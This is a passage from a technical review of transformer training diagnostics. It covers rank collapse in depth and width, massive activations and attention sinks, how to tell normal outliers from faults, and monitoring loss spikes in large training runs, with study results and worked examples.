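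Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, may have a similar effect. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for how the correlation changes from block to block and found that with dropout it settles below 1.

Scaling can also help once training has begun. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer of the older "post-norm" type, which normalises the residual stream itself after each update. At a high learning rate, its tokens became aligned early in training and the run diverged. Shrinking the updates enough, by up to a factor of 24, reversed the alignment before the run could diverge. The hidden states' variance rose and fell with the alignment, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the divergence.

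### Collapse with depth and collapse with width

The collapse described so far builds up over layers. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) identified another kind, which can happen within a single attention layer if the text is long enough. They call it collapse in width, where "width" means the number of tokens.

In an untrained network, each token in a text of $T$ tokens gives every token a weight of roughly $1/T$, so each receives roughly the average of the whole text. The attention matrix always has one eigenvalue of 1, which corresponds to this average. Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the other eigenvalues shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so making the text 100 times longer makes them ten times smaller. This spectral gap between the first eigenvalue and the rest lets the average dominate the output.

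Their measure of collapse is the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. They apply it to the matrix of dot products between tokens and prove that it approaches 1 as the text gets longer. The singular values of that matrix are the squares of those of the hidden states, so the strongest direction gets more weight than it would if they measured the hidden states directly. A stable rank near 1 can therefore overstate how similar the tokens are.

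Subtracting $1/T$ from every attention weight removes the gap. In experiments, this prevented collapse with width but only slowed collapse with depth. Both kinds of collapse occurred in untrained copies of BERT and similar models. Trained heads do not usually spread their attention evenly, so these results describe models before training.

### Causing a collapse on purpose

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) provide the most direct evidence of what collapse does to a network that has already learned something. They trained small language models with 12 or 24 layers and about 10 million parameters. After 1,500 steps, they gradually weakened the skip connections by multiplying the old hidden state by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.02 over the next 1,500 steps. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of its last layer, after centring, fell below 1.5, compared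 with a healthy value of nearly 8.

The collapsed networks had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats (the natural-logarithm units of the training loss), which was 1.73 to 1.94 nats higher than that of healthy networks. This is about the same as the loss of a model that predicts tokens from their frequencies alone, which is 7.64. Attention had become almost uniform, with an entropy of 0.94 to 0.99 of the maximum, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks. This is the opposite of attention entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on single tokens.

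Two of the first ten networks fell briefly below the threshold and recovered without treatment. The other eight stayed collapsed, as did all ten in a replication. Hofmann and Mäder trained copies of these collapsed networks for another 4,000 steps under various treatments. They counted a network's rank as recovered once it reached half the healthy value.

| Treatment | Rank recovered, main study | Rank recovered, replication |
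|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Extra loss terms that reward varied tokens (five versions) | 0 of 8 for each | 0 of 10 for each |
| Skip connection raised gradually to full strength | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Skip connection set at once to 0.1 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| Skip connection set at once to 0.3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Skip connection set to 0.3 after 500 more steps | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
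| Skip connection set to 0.3 after 3,000 more steps | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The extra loss terms failed because gradients did not reach the weights that had to change, not because the terms were too weak. One of them produced a gradient about 9% as large as that of the main loss, and even ten times the strength did not help. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the main loss gave the query and key weights of every block a gradient below 0.000001, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues derived this effect for untrained networks. Restoring the skip connection to full strength brought these gradients back before any weight had changed.

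Networks whose rank recovered after the skip connection was restored still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than that of healthy networks, though training time lost during the collapse may explain some of the gap.

Skip connections do not weaken to 2% of their strength by accident, and at 3% the 12-layer networks did not collapse. Hofmann and Mäder also tried extreme weight decay and very large initial weights in 24 runs with intact skip connections, and none collapsed. A more realistic fault is a learning rate that is too high. Multiplying it by 16 for 200 steps pushed the rank below the threshold within ten steps, but the query and key gradients did not vanish, and all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. They still ended 0.86 to 1.04 nats worse than copies trained without the increase.

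Hofmann and Mäder timed two activation statistics against the loss as the skip connection weakened. Neither changed before the loss rose, so neither gave early warning. The whole change happened within a few measurements, so the order might be different in a slower collapse.

### Partial collapse in trained models

No published report seems to describe full rank collapse in a released, fully trained model. Such a model would be little better than a table of word frequencies, so nobody would release it. The reported cases are partial or temporary.

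Masumura and Taki trained GPT-2 Medium (350 million parameters) and several image transformers, all with ordinary skip connections and feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 and a mid-sized image model, the most common cosine between two tokens was about 1 in every layer they plotted, so many tokens, though not all, had become parallel. The models still worked. With a modified attention mechanism, the group of parallel tokens disappeared and GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 20.9 to 19.6, a drop in loss of about 0.06 nats. The modification also changes other things about attention, so this small gain may not come from the tokens being more varied.

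Dovonon and colleagues found no single trend in token similarity across pretrained models. In four image transformers trained on ImageNet, tokens became more alike with depth, although the rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small image transformer the tokens became less alike, and in a BERT-type language model their similarity went up and down.

For larger language models, the evidence is harder to interpret. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the covariance between different tokens' hidden states generally rises with depth while the effective rank falls or stays low. It treats this as a tendency towards rank collapse that makes the models worse at representing documents for search. But the covariance also rises when the hidden states' norms grow, and a single token with a very large norm can lower the effective rank, so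 these two statistics alone can't establish that the tokens' hidden states have converged.

Temporary collapse seems to be a normal part of early training. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one-layer transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The average cosine between output positions rose quickly to about 0.95 while the loss plateaued and the model kept repeating the same number. The cosine fell again as the model learned where to attend. They found the same pattern in early checkpoints of two open language models, Pythia and OLMo. In OLMo-2 7B, the cosine fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Of Hofmann and Mäder's 26 healthy control runs, 24 fell below their collapse threshold within the first 160 steps, and all had recovered by step 550.

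Some similarity between tokens may be useful. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) concludes that collapse can be good or bad, since tokens can cluster in ways that suit the task. An image classifier, for example, needs only one answer per image, so it can lose some differences between patches without harm.

### Running the test

A reasonable probe set is a few dozen passages of ordinary, varied text, all cut to the same length. Dong and colleagues' 32 passages of 128 tokens are enough for a first look. The test records the residual stream after every block, drops padding and the first token, and scales each remaining hidden state to length 1. It then computes the statistics within each passage and averages them over passages, because it checks whether a model keeps the tokens of one text distinct.

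The main statistic is the mean cosine between pairs of token vectors at each layer. When there are many tokens, this is almost exactly the share of the vectors' squared length that they have in common, so a mean cosine of 0.99 leaves about 1% to distinguish one token from another. Trochelmann and colleagues report that other measures of rank collapse behave similarly in practice.

The full distribution of cosines should be plotted as well. If 30 of 100 tokens are identical and the rest are at right angles to them and to each other, the mean cosine is only 0.09, which looks healthy. A histogram would show the pairs of identical tokens as a separate peak at 1.

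A large average hidden state also raises the cosine, so *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) computes the cosine both before and after centring. The earlier example of 100 near-copies shows that a high rank after centring does not rule out collapse.

There is no agreed threshold. Hofmann and Mäder's limit of 1.5 suits their small networks, and a larger model needs its own baseline from a healthy checkpoint or a reference model of the same design. As a working rule, a reading would count as full collapse if all of the following hold:

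- The mean cosine is above about 0.99 in the later layers, and nearly all pairs of tokens are close to 1.
- The reading persists over several checkpoints after the first thousand or so training steps.
- The loss is close to that of a model that knows only token frequencies, which one can calculate by counting tokens in the training data.

If the distribution of cosine similarities has a peak at 1 but the loss is normal, the collapse is partial. The peak is evidence of a fault only if healthy models of the same design don't have it. If the loss is bad but the cosine similarities are ordinary, rank collapse is not the cause.

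Two further measurements help find the cause of a positive result. Running the same model on passages of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens distinguishes collapse with width, which gets worse as the passages get longer, from collapse with depth, which builds up from layer to layer at a fixed length. One backward pass gives the gradients of the query and key weights in each block. If these are close to zero, more training is unlikely to help, and the remedy is to change the skip connections or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

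## Telling normal outliers from faults: massive activations and attention sinks

The test for rank collapse leaves out the first token because, in most language models, that token's hidden state is very different from the others. The hidden state contains a few massive activations, and the token usually serves as the attention sink. Both patterns look like faults, but they occur in models that work well.

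Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace reports of attention sinks to 2019, when researchers studying early transformers saw attention heads focus on tokens with little meaning and called this "null attention" or a "no-op". Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 and showed that a model restricted to a window of recent tokens keeps its performance only if it can also attend to the sink tokens.

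Mingjie Sun and three co-authors described massive activations in 2024. As a rule of thumb, they count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) repeats this rule. When Sun's team set these values to zero, performance fell badly, but replacing each one with its average over many texts changed almost nothing. A trained model therefore depends on these values, although they carry hardly any information about the text.

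### From the first token to the sink

Sun and colleagues, a different group, traced the whole process in 2026 in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It starts with the attention mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. An early attention block therefore just multiplies that token's normalised vector by a fixed matrix, which turns the hidden state towards one particular direction, almost regardless of which token it is. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training. Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations later in a text, because in early layers they attend mainly to themselves and so go through nearly the same calculation.

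An early feed-forward block then amplifies this direction. In Llama 2 7B it is the fourth of the 64 blocks. A feed-forward block multiplies two expanded vectors entry by entry, and if both are roughly proportional to the input, the product grows with the input's square. For a few output channels, one direction $s$ dominates the result:

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

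Here $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised hidden state, $d$ is the number of channels, $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde{h}$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for channel $k$. With 4,096 channels, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets an output of 1,024 $\lambda_k$, while one with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 10 $\lambda_k$. The affected channels share nearly the same $s$, so they rise together in fixed proportions.

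The residual stream carries these values onwards. Most later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the values hardly change through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens at block 62.

In between, each block normalises the token before processing it. For example, normalisation turns a toy hidden state with four channels, (1,000, 500, 3, −2), into about (1.789, 0.894, 0.005, −0.004). Another token at (1,000, 500, −4, 1) becomes about (1.789, 0.894, −0.007, 0.002). Normalisation removes the extreme size and leaves the two vectors almost identical.

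A head multiplies this near-constant vector by its key matrix, so the key is also nearly the same for every text. Some heads learn queries that match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so they attend to the first token by default. No sink forms in heads whose queries match both kinds of key about equally well.

### Finer accounts of the amplifying step

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, locate the jump in one layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer (layer 7 in Qwen3 4B). Normalisation in real models also multiplies each channel by a learned scale, and the largest scales there fall on channels where the first token is already strong. The feed-forward block does most of the amplifying, but the learned scales affect how large the result becomes. This is compatible with the account of Sun and colleagues, who fold the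 scales into the next weight matrix. They also found two amplifying blocks in Qwen2.5 7B, so the jump does not always happen in a single layer.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenges the derivation's assumption that the block's nonlinear function, SiLU, leaves the first token's entries nearly unchanged. Of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, only Llama 2 7B came close to satisfying this assumption. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was only 0.23.

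The growth is still quadratic without that assumption. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If one input channel has a very large value $x$, some entries become nearly zero, but the remaining products still grow as $x^2$.

In every model, Mao and colleagues found one input channel that seems to control the effect. In Llama 3.2 1B it is channel 894. For one random text, its value was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. They then took random vectors, moved the largest entry of each into a chosen channel, and fed them to the block. Massive activations appeared when that channel was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742.

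The channel's link to attention sinks is less straightforward. Overwriting the channel on the first token with values below −7.5 cut the average attention to that token in the next layer from 0.89 to 0.46, but with any value above −2.5, attention stayed near 0.89. That range includes zero, an ordinary value for other tokens, so something else about the first token must also help create the sink.

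### What sinks are for

The first token's value vector usually has a very small norm. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a head that gives 0.95 of its attention to this token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The attention sink thus effectively turns the head off, but researchers disagree about whether models need a sink and, if so, why.

Barbero and colleagues see the attention sink as a way to limit over-mixing, the process behind rank collapse. They prove that one token's influence on another is bounded by a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its attention weights. If a path crosses between tokens at three layers and every weight falls from 0.3 to 0.03, its contribution falls by a factor of 1,000.

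Changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", had effects that spread much less through the hidden states when the prompt began with the model's special start token, which serves as its sink. This is only moderate evidence that the sink limits the spread, because removing a token the model was trained with can disturb it in other ways. A head in the model's first layer shows more clearly how a sink lets a head switch off. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector and so adds little to the head's output.

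The over-mixing view predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of attention heads above a strict sink threshold of 0.8 was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers serve to rescale the other values. An attention sink does this through the softmax, and a large entry in a hidden state does it through normalisation. For example, normalisation leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), so the ordinary entries shrink to a fifth of their size. The paper also describes residual sinks, which are channels that, unlike massive activations, have large values on nearly all tokens. In one model, the learned scale of such a channel fell as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others,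 so the channel shrinks the other entries and is then almost removed itself.

To see whether training depends on this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped the activations. Runs with a cap of 100 or lower diverged. A cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that depends on the input, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. This suggests the instability arose because the cap stopped attention heads from turning off their output.

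A proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) supports part of this view. It considers a task in which an attention layer must output the average of the tokens so far at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights must add up to one, so the layer can output zero only by attending to tokens whose values are nearly zero. Ordinary tokens cannot have such values, because the layer needs them to compute the average at the trigger. This leaves only the start token. Any single-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error therefore gives almost all its attention to the start token at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to one as desired.

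For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. If a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, replaces the softmax, the attention weights no longer have to add up to one, and a model can solve the task without a sink.

Sun and colleagues emphasise architecture more. They think that massive activations and attention sinks occur together because of how current models normalise, and that neither is necessary for good predictions.

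### Testing these views on 7B models

They trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. They measured the sink rate on 64-token texts with the usual threshold of 0.3, but counted a sink at any position in the first half of the text.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
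| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh (squashes each entry separately) instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
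| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The normalisation results are strong evidence that massive activations are incidental. Their size fell from 3,818 to 92 while perplexity and the share of sink heads stayed almost the same, so sinks can form without massive activations.

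The gating results are also less favourable to the idea that sinks are incidental. Sinks nearly disappeared without hurting performance when the gate depended on the current input, but a fixed gate left them in place. A model seems to need a way to switch a head off for particular tokens, and a sink provides one when nothing else does. Sun and colleagues themselves interpret sinks as a learned substitute for a gate, which fits Ran-Milo's theorem about softmax attention without gates.

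The two groups' results with Dynamic Tanh conflict. It did no harm in the 7B model, but in Qiu and colleagues' 2B experiments it gave a final loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for normalisation. The learning rate may explain the difference. The 2B baseline used a peak rate of 0.0043, but Dynamic Tanh diverged at that rate, so Qiu and colleagues had to train it at 0.0005. The 7B baseline used only 0.0003. Outlier-driven rescaling may therefore matter mainly at high learning rates, and some of the 2B gap in loss may come from the lower learning rate rather than from the missing outliers.

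Some results on context length count against the over-mixing view. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters and found practically no sinks at a training context of 128 tokens, and more as the context grew. But in Sun and colleagues' 7B models, raising the maximum training context from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the share of sink heads (42% to 46%), and training only on late positions, where there is most to mix, cut it to 13%. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. However, they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and the models trained only on late positions had never had to predict tokens that early, so the 13% figure may not describe how those models behave on long texts.

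Removing outliers from a trained model can damage it. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest activations in a small GPT model to zero. Accuracy fell from 63% to 26%, and the share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack (small input changes chosen to cause errors) fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. They also found that massive activations grew alongside robustness in image networks, including some that are not transformers. The zeroing experiment shows that the trained GPT model relies on its massive activations, but not that a model trained without them would be less robust.

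### Does either measure indicate health?

Sun and colleagues also varied the training settings of their standard design, and they call the sink rate a "robust proxy for optimization health".

| Training setting | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
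| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate that never decays | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Optimiser setting β₂ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| Optimiser setting β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice the training data | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The sink rate follows perplexity closely in nine of the ten models. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, is −0.74 over all ten and −0.99 without the model whose learning rate never decayed. That model's perplexity was among the worst, but someone watching only the sink rate would have taken it for one of the best.

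Activation size is a poor guide to model quality, with a rank correlation of −0.31. It rose and fell with quality as the learning rate changed, but the model with the largest value had mediocre perplexity, and the best model had one of the smallest values.

The sink rate also fails as a measure of health when comparing architectures. The model with linear feed-forward blocks had sinks in 58.9% of its heads and the worst perplexity in the table of design changes, while the model with a gate for each channel had sinks in 4.5% and a perplexity of 10.0. This is probably because the sink rate measures only one way of switching heads off. Within a single design, better training seems to produce more heads that switch off when they have nothing to add. A gate does the same job without a sink, so the rate falls although nothing is wrong. The rate is also low in heads with 8 dimensions, because they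 have little room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys.

The sink rate is therefore useful for comparing runs of one design on the same texts, and even then only alongside the loss.

### How the outliers develop during training

Massive activations are absent from an untrained network. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest to the median activation across the training checkpoints of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the middle layers the ratio rose until training ended at step 143,000, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the first few and last few layers it peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. A curve with five adjustable parameters fitted these histories with an average $R^2$ of 0.984, though with that many parameters the fit mainly shows that the ratio changes smoothly.

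The absolute size of the largest activation can change differently from the ratio. In a 24-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the largest activation rose rapidly early on and then shrank as the learning rate fell. In the 7B models, doubling the training data cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, while the sink rate rose from 46% to 63%. Neither a steady rise nor a slow decline is a warning sign by itself. It is better to compare a layer's activations with those of the same layer at the same step of an earlier, successful run.

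### Retraining heads that have become sinks

Some sink heads might still be damaged, as Schallon (2026) argues for the BLOOM language models in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. These models use ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, with a different slope for each head. In four of them, ranging from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31% to 44% of heads gave more than half their attention to the first token.

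Schallon reset the query, key and value weights of these heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, set their output weights to zero and trained only the reset heads. The number of heads with ordinary attention rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Further training without the reset did not restore ordinary attention in any of the heads, even after 15 passes through the data.

This shows that sink heads can learn to do something else, but not that the model improves. Perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on Schallon's held-out prompts. In a version trained on C4, a collection of web pages, perplexity fell from 32.4 to 29.3 on other C4 texts but rose to 29.6 on the held-out prompts. Schallon attributes this to specialisation in the new training text, which is plausible but also means that the gains may come from the extra training rather than the repair.

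In another experiment, Schallon reset 18 more heads, 14 of which had been healthy, and training perplexity fell as low as 12.7. If resetting healthy heads also helps, an improvement after resetting the sink heads is not evidence that they were damaged.

Schallon blames the damage on steep distance penalties, but the slope formula in the paper gives the affected heads the gentlest penalties. In a model with 16 heads per layer, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens lowers the attention score by about 71 in the first head and 0.4 in the last. The sinks are mostly in the last seven heads. A simpler explanation is that only heads with gentle slopes can reach the first token from far away, so only they can use it as an off switch.

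Shi and colleagues offer milder evidence that sinks can be too strong. They masked some channels of the attention input in a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, which weakened the sinks without removing them. With no further training, the model scored 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points higher on five tests. Its sinks may be somewhat stronger than is ideal, but gains this small do not suggest a fault.

### Splitting a fall in attention entropy

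Growing sinks can also set off a false alarm. People monitor attention entropy because a sharp fall can mean that training is failing, but entropy also falls when heads simply use the sink more. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, separate the two causes with an exact identity. Let $s$ be the attention that one token gives to the sink, and $\pi$ the way it divides the rest among the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Then

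$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi), \qquad H_b(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

Suppose a token gives 0.2 of its attention to the sink and spreads the rest evenly over eight other tokens. The entropy of its attention is 0.50 + 0.8 × 2.08 = 2.16, where 0.50 is the entropy of the split between the sink and the other tokens. If the sink's share grows to 0.8, with the rest still spread evenly, the entropy falls to 0.50 + 0.2 × 2.08 = 0.92. It also falls to 0.92 if the sink's share stays at 0.2 and the remaining attention narrows until its own entropy is 0.52. The head has become more selective among the other eight tokens only in the second case.

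One can record $s$ and $H(\pi)$ separately for each head. If both change, the share of the fall attributed to each depends on which one the calculation changes first, so it makes sense to average the results from the two orders.

Growth of the attention sink explained 30% of the fall in attention entropy during training in a model with 70 million parameters, 95% in one with 1 billion and 79% in one with 1.4 billion. In the two larger models, most of what looked like sharpening attention was therefore normal sink growth. Sinks also affect comparisons between heads. When Papamichalis and Ruane asked which of two heads was more similar to a third in ten pretrained models, 17% to 47% of the answers depended on whether they included the sink.

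### Normal ranges by design

The following values come from models that trained successfully. They are only a rough guide because the thresholds and texts differ between sources.

| Design | Largest activation | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax attention, 7B models (Sun and colleagues) | 1,400 to 3,800, or 12,000 without weight decay | 19% to 63% of heads |
| Standard, Llama 3.1 8B to 405B (Barbero and colleagues) | Not given | 46% to 78% of heads, at a threshold of 0.8 |
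| Standard, Pythia 14M, 1.4B and 12B (Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues) | 83, 2,350 and 3,200 times the median | Not given |
| Extra normalisation after each block, 7B (Sun and colleagues) | 92 to 520 | 42% to 45% of heads |
| Gated attention, 7B, gate per channel or head (Sun and colleagues) | 186 to 202 | 5% to 6% of heads |
| Gated attention, 2B (Qiu and colleagues) | 2,800 | Reduced |
| Gated attention, Qwen3-Next (Qiu and colleagues) | 38.5 | Weak |
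| Learned sink, GPT-OSS (Qiu and colleagues) | No massive activations | None on real tokens |
| Linear attention without softmax, 2B (Qiu and colleagues) | 510 | Not applicable |

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, has a learned sink built into its softmax, so a head can send its attention there instead of to a real token. It still has residual sinks, as does Qwen3-Next. Residual sinks probably also explain why a gated model's largest activation can be in the thousands. Small models may never reach the ratio of 1,000 used in the 2024 rule of thumb. The smallest Pythia model shows the same pattern with a ratio of only 83.

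The location of an extreme activation is probably more informative than its size for telling a normal outlier from a fault. In a standard model, normal massive activations appear on the first token or on punctuation, in the same few channels for every text, and only between the blocks that amplify them and the blocks that cancel them. Extreme values on ordinary words, in new channels or after the last block would deserve a closer look. These criteria are based on how massive activations form in healthy models, not on trials with faulty ones.

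Sinks can go missing because a text doesn't begin the way the training texts did, so one should check for this before treating their absence as a fault. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a special start token always in the first position. Leaving that token out at test time cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, with no change to the model's weights.

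## Watching a training run for loss spikes

Rank collapse and attention sinks can be measured in a single checkpoint, whereas a loss spike happens during a training run. Predicting a spike requires a quantity that changes before the loss does, and which quantity that is depends on what causes the spike.

### Narrow and wide spikes

The Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, publishes unusually full records of its training runs. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model with 70 billion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six later ones with 0.9 to 375 billion. Both reports define a spike by comparing the loss $y_t$ at step $t$ with a recent baseline:

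$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over the latest 1% of the run, which is about 12,500 steps for K2-V2. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and the rolling median. The constant 1.4826 converts this distance to a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful because an earlier spike in the window barely changes them.

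A step counts as a spike if $z_t$ is above 5. In K2-Horizon, an episode lasts from the first such step until $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

The largest K2-Horizon model had loss spikes of very different severity. In one, the loss jumped from about 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z-score of about 15, and training continued unaffected. Another began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The loss was still above normal when that branch of the run ended, 433 steps after the spike began. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point without a spike.

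The K2-V2 team rolls a run back to an earlier checkpoint only for wide loss spikes, because these sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. Narrow spikes usually correct themselves.

The z-score is mainly for analysing a run afterwards. The live monitor for the largest K2-Horizon model uses a simpler rule. Every 30 minutes it reads the last 35 minutes of losses, and it restarts the run if ten consecutive losses exceed 0.97 and the largest exceeds 1.2. A looser rule (five consecutive losses above 0.95, with the largest above 0.99) triggers only a notification.

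Fixed thresholds like these need adjusting when the data change. The second phase of this model's training used a new data mixture, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and was still 0.98 at the end. The loss would therefore have exceeded the 0.97 threshold throughout, even though training was healthy.

The table counts spike episodes in the K2-Horizon runs. "Kept" episodes are on the path that led to the final model, and "discarded" episodes are on branches abandoned when the run resumed from a checkpoint.

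| Model | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B (4B active per token) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 7B model had far more spikes than the 32B model, so spikes did not simply become more common with size. Some of that difference may come from the definition of a spike, because a smaller jump reaches a z-score of 5 when the loss is very smooth. The loss curve of a finished model can also leave out most of the episodes. For the first phase of the 375B model, it would show 83 of the 267.

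The learning rate probably affects when spikes occur. In the 0.9B run, where the rate decayed throughout, 91% of spike episodes fell in the first 40% of training. In the other runs, which held the rate at its peak, 43% to 67% did. The 0.9B model also differs from the others in size and training length. But K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters and also used a decaying rate, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training too.

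### A spike with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to produce a loss spike. Farid uses one whose loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2/2$, so training should bring the product of the weights to 1. Gradient descent changes each weight by minus the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. If $e = w_1 w_2 - 1$ is the current error, the error after one step is

$$e' = e\,\big[\,1 - \eta\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \eta^2\, e\, w_1 w_2\,\big]$$

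When the error is small, the last term hardly matters, and each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The sum $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply it rises around the solution.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the curvature at (1, 1) is 2 and the multiplier is 0, so a small error disappears almost completely in one step. At (2, 0.5), the curvature is 4.25 and the multiplier is −1.125. Each step overshoots the solution, which flips the sign of the error and makes it 12.5% larger. After 20 steps, a tiny error has grown about tenfold and the loss about a hundredfold. In general, errors shrink only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 4 here.

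The loss is zero at both points, so it can't show that one of them is unstable. This is the basic reason to expect that a measurement inside the network could give a warning that the loss does not.

The growth also tends to stop itself. Each step multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 e^2$, so the two weights become closer in size unless the error is too large. This moves them along the valley towards (1, 1), where the curvature is lowest. In a run by Farid with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rose from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps and then decayed. The curvature ended at 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11. At even higher learning rates, the run diverges.

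### Adam's outdated gradient estimate

Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which gives every weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of a weight's gradient $g_t$, and another, $v_t$, of the squared gradient, called the second moment. Leaving out some small corrections, it computes

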